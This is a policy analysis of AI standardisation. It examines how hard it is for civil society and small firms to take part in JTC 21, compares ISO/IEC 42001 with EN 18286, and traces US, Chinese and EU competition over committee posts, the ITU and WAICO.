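Time is the largest obstacle. Two of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that a European or international standard usually takes two to five years, and that standards in a new field such as AI are likely to take closer to five. One of them, Philippe Saint-Aubin, who worked on JTC 21 for ETUC, estimated that each standard takes him two hours a month in the early stages and about ten when the group is resolving comments. JTC 21 had about 35 projects in early 2025. At Saint-Aubin's rates, following all of them would take 70 to 350 hours a month, the equivalent of half a full-time post to more than two.

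Civil society interviewees said they had to attend nearly every meeting to be taken seriously, starting with the early ones where little seems to happen. Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, said missing a single meeting could leave a newcomer confused about the discussion. In some national committees, consumer representatives who missed meetings lost their good standing under the rules, and the committees then disregarded their contributions.

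Many groups cannot join the standards work. An outside organisation can apply to join JTC 21 as a liaison, but it needs members in at least four CEN-CENELEC countries. Fewer than a quarter of the workshop participants who answered the poll said their organisation met this condition. To become one of the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, a group needs a mandate from organisations in at least two-thirds of EU member states, and none of the respondents' organisations had one. The Commission also funds only one organisation for each of the four interests.

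No organisation has a funded place to represent people at risk of discrimination, although preventing discrimination is one of the AI Act's main aims. Equinet, the network of Europe's national equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, take part without one. The 2012 regulation that created the four categories dealt mainly with ordinary products, so legislators had little reason then to include equality. The planned revision would be an obvious opportunity to add it.

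Fees and paperwork make it harder to take part. National bodies charge for membership, a small expense for a multinational, and experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. By then a working group may have settled much of a draft. Stakeholder organisations can appeal against a decision, but Giovannini said that appeals take too much work for ANEC to use them as often as it would like.

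Some groups are absent for reasons other than exclusion. Giovannini asked a coalition of fifteen groups that specialise in AI policy how to reword the Act's vaguest requirements, and received no answers. Saint-Aubin found national unions much more interested in health and safety standards than in AI standards. He thought that even with more money, ETUC would struggle to find people willing to do the work. A group with few staff may reasonably decide that it can achieve more by lobbying legislators, who at least meet partly in public.

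Small companies describe similar difficulties. Few of the organisations that Kilian and colleagues interviewed were actively involved in AI standards. Most of the small and medium-sized ones took part "rarely" or "irregularly", because they lacked staff and did not know how the process worked. Several thought the process favoured large corporations, and some called the discussions one-sided. They have a lot at stake, since companies expected compliance to require about €100,000 a year for staff and 10–20% of their founders' or managers' time.

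But small companies and consumer groups want different things from standards committees. Kilian and colleagues recommend fewer and simpler standards, while a consumer group may want a demanding test that a start-up would find expensive. Adding more small firms would make the committees fairer to industry as a whole, but it might not help the people whom AI systems assess.

### What the EU pays

The European Commission gives these average yearly grants to the four recognised stakeholder organisations:

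| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

Together this comes to about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards for all kinds of products, and AI is only a small part of that work. If an expert costs about as much as the compliance staff in Kilian and colleagues' interviews, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four people to cover all the standards that affect European workers.

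The Commission cites its own 2025 evaluation, which found that EU money mostly offsets what these organisations spend on standards work. This is weak evidence that the funding is enough, because their spending doesn't include work they couldn't afford to do, such as sending an expert to a working group. The evaluation also found that the organisations still struggled with how long and expensive the process was, and with a shortage of skills.

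The EU also funds individuals and projects. The StandICT programme offered €2.925 million over two years to European standards specialists in many fields, though Kilian and colleagues complain that it was not aimed at start-ups or small firms. The Commission has also paid for projects to help civil society and small firms take part in AI standards, and is helping AFNOR, the French standards body, prepare training for current and future members of JTC 21.

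Giovannini argued that policymakers should either increase the funding substantially or stop using standards to carry out public policy. She has an interest in this because ANEC receives some of the money, but her argument is sound. The EU chose to send questions about rights to committees where attendance depends on having paid staff. Funding a few more experts would cost very little compared with what companies will spend complying with the standards.

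### What these groups have achieved

The clearest achievements are procedural. In January 2023 SBS and ETUC persuaded JTC 21 to set up its task group on inclusiveness. The group meets monthly, and its active members include the Commission and a few industry representatives. By December 2025 it had produced twelve issues of a public newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers and is one of the few regular sources on the committee's work. In November 2025, after surveying the committee's experts, the group presented proposals to the Copenhagen plenary for widening participation. The proposals are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders cannot see whether JTC 21 has adopted them.

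More groups now attend JTC 21 meetings. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in the committee, an auditing non-profit called ForHumanity. ETUC reports that it attended a later meeting in Copenhagen with ANEC, SBS, Equinet and 5Rights.

SBS holds the most powerful position of any of these organisations, because its convenor in Working Group 2 judges when there is consensus on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But a convenor is supposed to be neutral and cannot simply write in what small firms want. In late 2025 the group was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk management draft. To save time, it had set aside contributions for a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026. The catalogue could matter a great deal to consumers and workers if it names the harms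 a provider has to consider.

There is much less evidence that the texts themselves changed. Saint-Aubin once commented on a 60-page standard and found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that ANEC worked on another standard for six years and changed one line. Participants without a computing background had more success in a group at IEEE, the engineers' association. They prompted annexes on cultural differences and the law in different countries for a standard on algorithmic bias, and led the work of identifying whom an AI system might affect.

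No public source seems to trace any wording in a JTC 21 standard to a consumer, worker or equality group. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of rights. That may be true, but the working documents are confidential, so the public can't see where they succeeded or failed.

### How industry participants describe the work

The fullest account from industry comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's interview with David Filip, who worked for Huawei's research centre in Ireland and led an SC 42 working group on trustworthy AI. He agreed that few organisations other than large companies can pay people to work on standards full time. But he described civil society as useful and welcome. Saint-Aubin had helped plan the group's work and drawn its attention to decent working conditions, while the other members tended to think about industry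 and innovation. Filip said including more people slows agreement but is worth it, partly because groups that helped write a standard are less likely to attack it later.

Filip also said that even industry experts are lucky to see one to three lines of their own in a finished standard. If so, ETUC's footnote looks more like the usual result of contributing than a snub. A company with several experts on the committee still has several chances to get its wording in, and more if it supplied the first draft.

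Other participants rejected the idea that the committee was deciding questions of rights. Ansgar Koene of the consultancy EY, who led a JTC 21 working group, said that experts "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define them. They preferred to write procedures that a public authority could use to check a system against its own limits. Professor James Davenport gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. No UK or EU law specifies whether the shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women or match the mix of applicants, and he thought it unreasonable for politicians to expect a standards committee to choose.

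This description of the committee's habits is credible and fits JTC 21's early documents on bias. It is a weaker defence of the outcome, because it suits many companies to let each provider set its own limits. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. If the committee declines to debate fairness, companies can set their own limits without having to win that argument.

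Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor the Ada Lovelace Institute quotes a named interviewee from Microsoft, Amazon, Google or IBM, the US companies that critics mention most. Confidentiality only partly excuses the companies' silence, because CEN-CENELEC's copyright policy lets contributors keep using their own text as long as this does not harm sales of the finished standard. A company that considers the critics unfair could probably publish some of its proposals, and so could ANEC and ETUC.

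## Comparing the texts: do AI standards converge, and on whose terms?

Outsiders can compare the texts the committees produce, even though they cannot follow the committees' internal arguments. The most useful pair to compare is ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on managing AI, and EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote after a long dispute over whether Europe could simply use the international text.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

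In December 2023, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 for any organisation that provides or uses AI, including a bank that only buys a chatbot. Under the text in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must write criteria for which risks are acceptable, assess its risks against them, and choose controls (measures that reduce or otherwise change a risk). An annex lists reference controls. The organisation must explain in a "statement of applicability" which controls it uses and which it leaves out, and its managers then accept the remaining risk. It must also have a process for assessing how its AI could affect individuals and society.

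ISO and IEC use the same clause numbers and much of the same wording in all their management system standards. A company that already follows their information security standard can therefore add ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing procedures. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are among the companies that hold certificates for it.

### The dispute over using it for the AI Act

Large US technology companies had a practical reason to push for ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, which would spare them a second set of procedures. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay because it kept the subject at the international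 level, though this is hard to prove. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the subject line by line and follow international standards only where they fitted.

By then the Commission had indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the final Act. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the first such signal, from the AI Office, to May 2024. In January 2025 the Commission said that ISO is concerned with risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. It later told the Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems.

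ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard. CEN and CENELEC put it out for enquiry in November 2025, and Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) dates the European edition to March 2026, four months before EN 18286 came out. European companies can follow ISO/IEC 42001 and get certified, but doing so gives them no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Competing definitions of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and the effect can be good or bad. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, reproduced by iTeh Standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm includes interference with fundamental rights.

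Suppose a lender's new scoring software reduces its losses but wrongly rejects more people from one district. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the risk assessment can include both the savings and the wrongful rejections, and managers may decide that the savings matter more. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO/IEC definition of risk would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". Under the European definition, the savings do not count towards the risk. In the European draft, the severity of a risk to rights depends partly on how many people are affected, whether any of them are under 18 and whether the harm can be undone.

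The Commission's summary is a little unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires organisations to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for themselves. A note allows them to use a definition of risk based on harm, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ISO and IEC publish for committees that write safety standards. A better objection is that nothing obliges a company to choose that definition, or to give harm to people priority over its own objectives.

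The definition of risk in EN 18286 closely follows Guide 51, which is itself an ISO and IEC document, and this also complicates the idea of a contest between Europe and the international bodies. ISO and IEC already had one definition for management and another for product safety, and SC 42 chose the management one. According to the same expert, nobody in SC 42 challenged that choice until JTC 21 considered it in light of the Act. Habit may therefore explain SC 42's choice as well as lobbying does.

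### Other differences between the two standards

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| What the management system covers | The organisation's AI activities, within limits it sets | A set of AI systems that the provider lists |
| Objectives | Set by the organisation to fit its AI policy | Measurable goals for consistently meeting legal requirements |
| Choice of measures | The organisation may leave out a listed control if it justifies this | The provider must choose a way to meet every essential requirement that applies |

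The last row probably matters most in practice. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, but the company can drop a control partly because its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. A provider following EN 18286 cannot drop human oversight or record-keeping on that ground if the Act requires them.

In *EN 18286*, a presentation for the British standards body BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare that standard with ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause. They rate the overlap as high on leadership, planning, staff and internal review. They find that EN 18286 adds requirements for each AI system, such as checks before release, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents to the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on telling users about incidents, but a company may leave it out.

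BSI sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in both standards. It also wrongly states on one slide that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need an outside assessment. The clause comparison is more reliable, because readers can check much of it against the texts.

Hallensleben objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with organisations while the Act deals with products. EN 18286 only partly avoids this problem. Two of its main clauses cover the design, testing and use of each AI system, but the rest govern the provider's organisation and closely resemble ISO/IEC 42001. Neither standard sets an acceptable level of risk.

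### Recommendations and testable requirements

Many international AI standards, such as SC 42's guidance on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894), contain only recommendations. Corporate Europe Observatory's expert blamed lobbying by technology companies, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". A simpler explanation is that SC 42's members come from countries with very different laws and can agree more easily on a "should", which obliges nobody to change anything. Both explanations are plausible, and the public record does not show which matters more.

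*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity with the Act. A company could disregard all of the guidance and still claim to have followed it. The brief also warns against writing too many requirements, especially abstract or open-ended ones.

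ISO/IEC 42001 contains plenty of requirements, but it gives auditors little basis for calling a company's risk criteria too lax. They can check only that the criteria have been written. EN 18286 is somewhat stricter. It also defines "requirement" more narrowly, because JTC 21 deleted the reference to "generally implied" needs from ISO's usual definition.

European standards will not set a pass mark for every legal duty either. The Joint Research Centre accepts that a standard may be unable to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. Where it can't, the Centre wants the standard to specify how providers must choose them and what evidence they must keep. Compliance with such a standard would be easier to check than compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, but much of the checking would still concern how the provider chose its threshold.

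European and international texts differ less on more technical subjects. According to the brief, existing ISO/IEC security controls partly apply to AI, and a planned international list of transparency information could be a solid foundation for European work. The brief found the largest differences in risk management, and also gaps in the international work on data.

### Forces for convergence

Trade law gives governments a reason to use international standards. In 2002, Peru won a case against the EU under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, the same rule that worked against China's WAPI standard. EU law reserved the name "sardines" for one species, while an international food standard let sellers use it for others with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Peru had to prove the international standard was an effective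 and appropriate way to achieve the EU's aims, and that Peru had done so.

A country that challenged the EU over ISO/IEC 42001 would have a harder task, because it would have to show that a standard that lets companies set their own risk criteria can achieve the AI Act's aims. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so they come under a separate WTO code, which makes an exception where an international standard gives insufficient protection. In addition, the agreement covers goods, not services, and many companies sell AI as an online service. WTO rules therefore put pressure on the EU to justify its own AI standards, but probably do not prevent it from writing them.

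The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have also agreed, with ISO and IEC respectively, to give international work "appropriate priority", provided that the resulting standards meet European legal and market requirements. According to figures from December 2023 cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions of ISO standards, and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions of IEC standards. Adoption is therefore routine, but these figures cover all subjects, and the rate for AI may differ. The European Commission thinks that some of SC 42's texts may suit the Act, partly because European experts helped write them with EU law in mind.

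Published mappings make it easier to work with several frameworks at once. NIST has issued tables that match parts of its AI Risk Management Framework to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, and the draft of EN 18286 has annexes that match it to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001. A company can use these mappings to find documents prepared for one framework that it can reuse for another.

A match in such a table shows that two texts cover the same subject, but not that they require the same thing. For example, NIST recommends that organisations determine and document how much risk they will tolerate, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to set risk criteria. Although the provisions correspond closely, a cautious company and a reckless one could both satisfy them.

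### Forces for divergence

Europe writes its own standards where it considers the international ones inadequate, and those standards also reach CEN and CENELEC members outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) presents the British edition as a way to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. British companies that sell AI in the EU therefore have a good reason to use it, although British law does not require them to.

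China makes some of its national standards mandatory. One of them, GB 45438-2025, has specified since September 2025 how companies must label AI-generated content. A visible label on an image must have characters whose height is at least 5% of the image's shortest side, and the file's metadata must identify the content as AI-generated. An inspector can quickly test both requirements, though a label is much easier to specify than an acceptable risk of discrimination. China also adopted an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a voluntary national standard in 2024.

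The United States relies mainly on voluntary frameworks at the federal level. NIST adapted its definition of risk from ISO's general risk management standard, which is also the source of the "effect of uncertainty" wording in ISO/IEC 42001. The American and international texts are therefore fairly close in substance, and the larger difference from Europe is in legal force.

Even the same standard can have different legal effects in different jurisdictions. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity in the EU and is voluntary in China, but following it could have formed part of a company's legal defence under Colorado's 2024 AI law. Industrial and foreign policy strongly influenced these choices.

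### Fragmentation or weak common standards

Differing standards cost companies money, especially when each market requires its own tests. In 2006, Maggie Chen, Tsunehiro Otsuki and John Wilson used a World Bank survey of 619 firms in 17 developing countries and found that testing procedures in importing countries reduced the firms' exports by about 9%. The study long predates the AI rules, so the figure may not apply to software. But the study suggests that countries could save companies a lot by accepting each other's test results, even where their standards differ.

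Having EN 18286 as well as ISO/IEC 42001 probably places only a modest extra burden on companies. According to BSI's comparison, a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 has much of the organisational part in place. Most of what remains, such as technical documentation and incident reports, is work that the Act requires of high-risk providers anyway. The year of delay may have been a greater burden, since it left companies without a standard to prepare for. Convergence also helps some companies more than others. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that international standards are most useful to companies that operate in several jurisdictions, and less useful to small firms.

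If ISO/IEC 42001 had been used for the Act, a provider could have gained a presumption of conformity for a management system built around risk criteria it had set itself. An authority that thought those criteria too lax would have had to rebut the presumption. A weak standard could also be hard to strengthen later, because companies that had paid for certification would have a reason to resist changes.

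The Commission therefore seems right to have refused ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. The case for separate European texts is much weaker for vocabulary, log formats and measurement methods, where a common standard saves work and rarely determines how much protection people get.

### Similar wording and actual practice

Comparing the texts of standards cannot show how companies apply them. In 2011, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, differed in how thoroughly they applied it, and that the more thorough ones had better environmental performance. Two AI developers certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could differ in the same way, and they could also use different risk criteria.

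Companies' practices can also be more uniform than the texts. A multinational may find it cheaper to follow the strictest standard everywhere than to run separate procedures for Europe, China and the United States. Researchers could test this by comparing companies' risk criteria, statements of applicability and audit reports across markets. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to keep some of these records, but it does not require them to publish any.

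## Government records: the United States, China and the EU compete over AI standards

Governments increasingly treat the wording of AI standards as a matter of national power. Many in Washington share the fear in the title of *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. National strategies, membership lists and lists of committee officers provide a partial check on that claim. These records show more about what governments want than about what they get, because they don't record whose wording a committee adopted.

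### Three national systems

The United States leaves most standards to the private sector. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. Under Circular A-119, from the White House budget office (OMB), officials may join these bodies' committees but should not dominate them, and an agency that uses a government standard instead of a private one has to explain why.

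NIST mostly brings people together and coordinates federal work on AI standards. In 2024 it drafted a plan for promoting those standards abroad, and ANSI (2024) submitted a coordinated response on behalf of the US standards community. NIST lists everyone who commented, including trade associations, companies and AI safety groups. Outsiders can therefore see who tried to influence the plan, whereas they can see less of the drafting in JTC 21.

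In China the state steers standard-setting, and the government's Standardization Administration represents the country in ISO and IEC. In October 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council issued a national standardisation outline with a target of 85% alignment between Chinese and international standards. Barrett (2024), in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, finds it unclear whether this means exporting Chinese standards or adopting international ones at home. The outline's term for the target, a "conversion rate" for international standards, suggests adoption. A 2024 plan for the AI industry called for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and for participation in more than 20 international ones.

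TC 260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, works closely with the country's internet regulator. Its 2024 security requirements for generative AI require a model to refuse at least 95% of test questions that it should not answer, some of them political. State direction can therefore produce the testable thresholds that European committees tend to avoid, but these thresholds partly serve purposes that many countries would reject.

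In the EU, the Commission requests standards and private organisations draft them. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission worried about the influence of companies from outside Europe, which led to the separate EEA count in votes on requested standards. The strategy also set up what Barrett calls an excellence hub to guide standards work across the member states. The Commission sent its request for AI standards only to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI, where companies take part directly.

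The three systems are less different than these descriptions suggest. In its 2021 outline, China called for a larger role for industry, although Barrett cites observers who say that the state and Chinese industry have grown closer at the same time. The US, the EU and Australia have all called for standards that reflect their values in published strategies, after decades of leaving standards largely to companies.

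### Büthe and Mattli on who wins

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli developed a well-known explanation of why some countries do better than others in ISO and IEC. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) draws on a survey of standards managers and experts that they ran in 2001 and 2002. It covered manufacturers in the US, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK, in five industries: chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel. They received 1,385 responses, a rate of 32%.

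Most firms in the US (87%) and Europe (95%) expected standard-setting to keep moving to the international level. But 93% of European firms thought standards should be developed "first and foremost" internationally, compared with 52% of US firms.

Büthe and Mattli attribute this gap to "institutional complementarity", meaning how well a country's own institutions fit the international ones. ISO and IEC committees settle the scope of a standard early and rarely reopen it, so firms need to hear about a project in time to influence it. The committees also try to accommodate each country's objections, which works best for a country with a single agreed position. Most European countries have one national standards body, organised much like ISO, that passes news to firms and combines their views. The US has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which reserve advance information for their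 own members. American firms therefore tend to hear about projects late and to contradict each other.

The survey supports this account. US firms reported more often than European firms that the first proposal for an international standard differed from what they already did. Firms on both sides rated being involved, and being involved early, as the most important reasons for success. The US disadvantage is hard to explain by national power, since the US and Europe were evenly matched, or by committees simply looking for the best technical solution, since then neither side should have done systematically worse.

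In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), which summarizes a later book, Büthe and Mattli report that US interests tend to prevail in international accounting standards, where American institutions fit better, and European interests in product standards. American power was the same in both fields, so it cannot explain the difference.

The survey is limited evidence because it records firms' own impressions, is more than twenty years old, and does not cover the software industry or Chinese firms. American managers who disliked international standards may also have remembered the bad proposals better than the good ones.

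### How well the explanation fits AI

The history of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that the Commission found unsuitable, partly fits the theory. SC 42 approved the project in October 2020, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). CEN and CENELEC did not set up JTC 21 until June 2021, so Europe had no joint AI committee to agree on a position when SC 42 decided what the standard would cover. But individual European countries were already taking part in SC 42, and several supplied editors, so timing is probably not the whole explanation.

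Multinational companies are a bigger problem for the theory, which assumes that a firm depends on the institutions of its home country. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft leads SC 42's working group on foundational standards as a nominee of the Irish standards body. A US company with offices in Dublin, Paris and Berlin can use three well-coordinated European bodies as well as those at home. The fragmentation of the American system therefore does little harm to the largest AI developers, though it may still hurt a small US firm with no foreign office.

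Büthe and Mattli found in 2011 that states played little part in private rule-making, but that view is hard to maintain now that the United States, China and the EU all have standards strategies. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation based on a new database of ISO's work, concludes that political, economic and strategic factors drive standardisation there. Institutional fit still helps explain who is well placed to influence a text, but it is no longer a sufficient explanation.

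### American strategy up to December 2026

US policy on AI standards has stayed fairly consistent across administrations. NIST's first plan for federal involvement recommended deeper and longer-term participation (Digital Watch Observatory, *USA outlines plan for federal engagement in AI standardisation*). Its global engagement plan of July 2024 carried out an order from President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST reissued the plan in April with only minor editorial updates (record for Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*).

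The AI Action Plan of July 2025 changed the tone of the US approach more than the approach itself. It commits the US to using its position in standards bodies to promote American values and "counter authoritarian influence" (quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan*, 2025). It also predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards. Büthe and Mattli's survey gives reason to doubt this for ISO and IEC, since the huge American market did not bring first proposals closer to American practice. The prediction is more plausible for software, because a large developer can spread a protocol by building it into its products.

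In February 2026 CAISI, NIST's centre for testing advanced models, launched an initiative on AI agents (systems that act with some autonomy). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three parts: industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies; open-source protocols; and research on agents' security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, CAISI's aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Companies had little time to respond. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists three comment deadlines between 9 March and 2 April.

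China is working on the same subject. Its national AI subcommittee named agents and AI chips among its priorities in December 2025, according to *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. If early involvement matters as much as Büthe and Mattli found, China's national drafts could strongly influence later international ones.

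The US does not seem to have left any of the main bodies that write AI standards. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, but the ITU was not among them. The order could not have withdrawn the US from ISO, because the American member is ANSI, a private body. The US is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. UNESCO has adopted recommendations on AI ethics and has liaison status in SC 42, but it does not write technical standards.

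Low attendance may be a greater problem than withdrawal. Barrett finds that some Western countries, including the US, have let their participation and leadership in ISO and IEC level off or decline, despite the strategies. He sees a similar gap between announcements and work in a US–EU mechanism for sharing information on standards. He notes that some have called it simply an agreement to exchange emails.

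### China's plans and the new organisation in Shanghai

China announced its action plan three days after the American one. According to Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, it was narrower than the US plan and dealt mainly with international governance, standards and norms. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* argues that China wants to move AI standards to the ITU, where states have the final say, as Huawei attempted with New IP. The plan also names ISO and IEC, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), so the ITU is only part of China's approach.

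Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Neither the US nor any EU country is a member. Serbia is a member, although its standards body also belongs to CEN and CENELEC.

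It is unclear whether WAICO will do much about standards. Its three priorities are building countries' AI capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. But according to Fudan University, President Xi Jinping said in November 2025 that he hoped it would foster cooperation on "governance rules and technological standards". SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead its members to adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

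WAICO could affect standards without writing any, if its members used it to agree on positions before ISO or ITU meetings. It would then do for them some of what CEN and CENELEC do for European countries. According to Büthe and Mattli's theory, this coordination would give members an advantage.

### Who holds the posts

SC 42's annual plans list its officers and the national bodies they come from. The table counts the posts in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) and *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), including co-convenors from partner committees.

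| Country | Posts in 2024 | Posts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 4 |
| Ireland | 2 | 4 |
| Japan | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 1 |
| Other countries | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 19 |

The United States holds the most senior posts in SC 42. Wael Diab has chaired the committee since its creation and is due to stay until the end of 2027, and ANSI runs the secretariat. China's only post is the leadership of Working Group 5, on computational approaches, which Chinese experts have led since it began. China used to have more posts, and a 2024 list of former officers shows Chinese experts in five of 17 past posts, some in short-lived study groups.

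Nationality is a poor guide to whose interests an officer knows best. The Irish nominees include Janczarski, who has a connection to an American company, and David Filip, who worked for the Chinese company Huawei in 2022. A count by country leaves out these connections.

Officers also do different work from editors. Of the 11 projects for which SC 42 reappointed editors in October 2020, four had British editors, two had French editors, two had German editors, and one each had an Indian, a Japanese and a Chinese editor. None had an American editor, even though an American chaired the committee. The Chinese editor's project was a technical report, which contains no requirements. This list is old, but a current list of editors would be more useful than the list of officers.

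China is more prominent in some related committees. A Chinese expert chairs the international committee on brain-computer interfaces, and another leads an advisory group on unmanned aircraft, according to SESEC.

Leadership at the ITU has been similarly mixed. Houlin Zhao of China headed it from 2015 to 2022, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the US succeeded him. Noah Luo of Huawei chaired its study group on multimedia, which covers video surveillance. But researchers from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes chaired its temporary groups on AI for health and on machine learning in 5G networks.

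### Facial recognition at the ITU

The most specific evidence of Chinese influence concerns surveillance. In December 2019 the Financial Times, citing leaked documents, reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. One draft suggested uses such as police checks in public places and confirming employees' attendance at work. Critics objected that this went beyond technical specification into policy.

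Encode, an AI policy group, links the proposals to a Chinese effort to supply surveillance technology to African countries. ITU standards are voluntary, but many developing countries base policy on them because they have few experts to write their own. A company whose product already matches an ITU standard then has an advantage in public tenders. It can also say the product meets a UN agency's standard, which sounds like a stronger endorsement than it is.

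The reports establish that Chinese companies tried to shape these standards, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects. Chinese companies were already selling cameras and facial recognition abroad, and governments did not need an ITU standard to watch their citizens. To show an effect, researchers would have to compare the proposals with the adopted texts, then find tenders or laws that relied on those texts.

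The case still matters because the drafts dealt directly with how police and employers might use the technology. Western companies could have sent experts to contest them. When states and companies stay away from the ITU because they distrust it, those who attend can more easily get their wording adopted.

### Whether China is taking over

Barrett used more than two decades of annual reports and other records, covering all subjects, to show that China is now the most active participant in ISO and IEC taken together. The number of leadership posts China holds in their technical committees has increased between five- and 17-fold.

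Barrett compared these figures with several measures of national innovation. China's rise mostly matched its growth in output, while European countries held more posts than their innovation would predict. He concludes that nobody has captured the two organisations so far, though the risk could emerge later. The multiple is probably large partly because China held so few posts at the start.

Counts of proposals are even harder to interpret. Chinese authorities have offered companies subsidies or tax credits based on how many experts they send or proposals they submit. These incentives raise concerns about the state's role, but they also encourage companies to submit weak proposals. A rise in submissions may therefore not mean that committees are accepting more proposals.

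The Federation of American Scientists also accuses China of coercing its companies to vote as a bloc. Bloc voting could matter in a body where companies vote, such as 3GPP, but it matters much less in SC 42, where China has one vote among 49 participating members, however many companies it sends.

China would need allies to control the outcome. Of the 27 participating members listed for the November 2025 meeting of SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, six belong to WAICO and ten to CEN and CENELEC. ISO normally rejects a draft if more than a quarter of the votes are negative. In a group with this membership, the six WAICO countries would be one vote short of blocking a draft if everyone voted, while the ten European countries could block it easily. Neither group always votes together, but the comparison suggests that Europe has more voting power there than China.

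Public records rarely show whose arguments prevailed. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) lists 34 resolutions passed at the October 2024 meeting, unanimously unless otherwise noted. By the time a committee votes, its members have usually settled or dropped their disagreements. Barrett recommends that standards bodies publish votes, proposals and levels of contribution, which would allow a proper test of the takeover claim.

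Tim Rühlig, a China analyst at the EU's security studies institute, says in a comment published by Encode that only a tiny share of Chinese technical standards reflect authoritarian values. But he says those few could have a large effect internationally because users take an accepted standard for granted. If he is right, governments should closely examine the few standards that affect surveillance or censorship, and worry much less about the total number of Chinese proposals.

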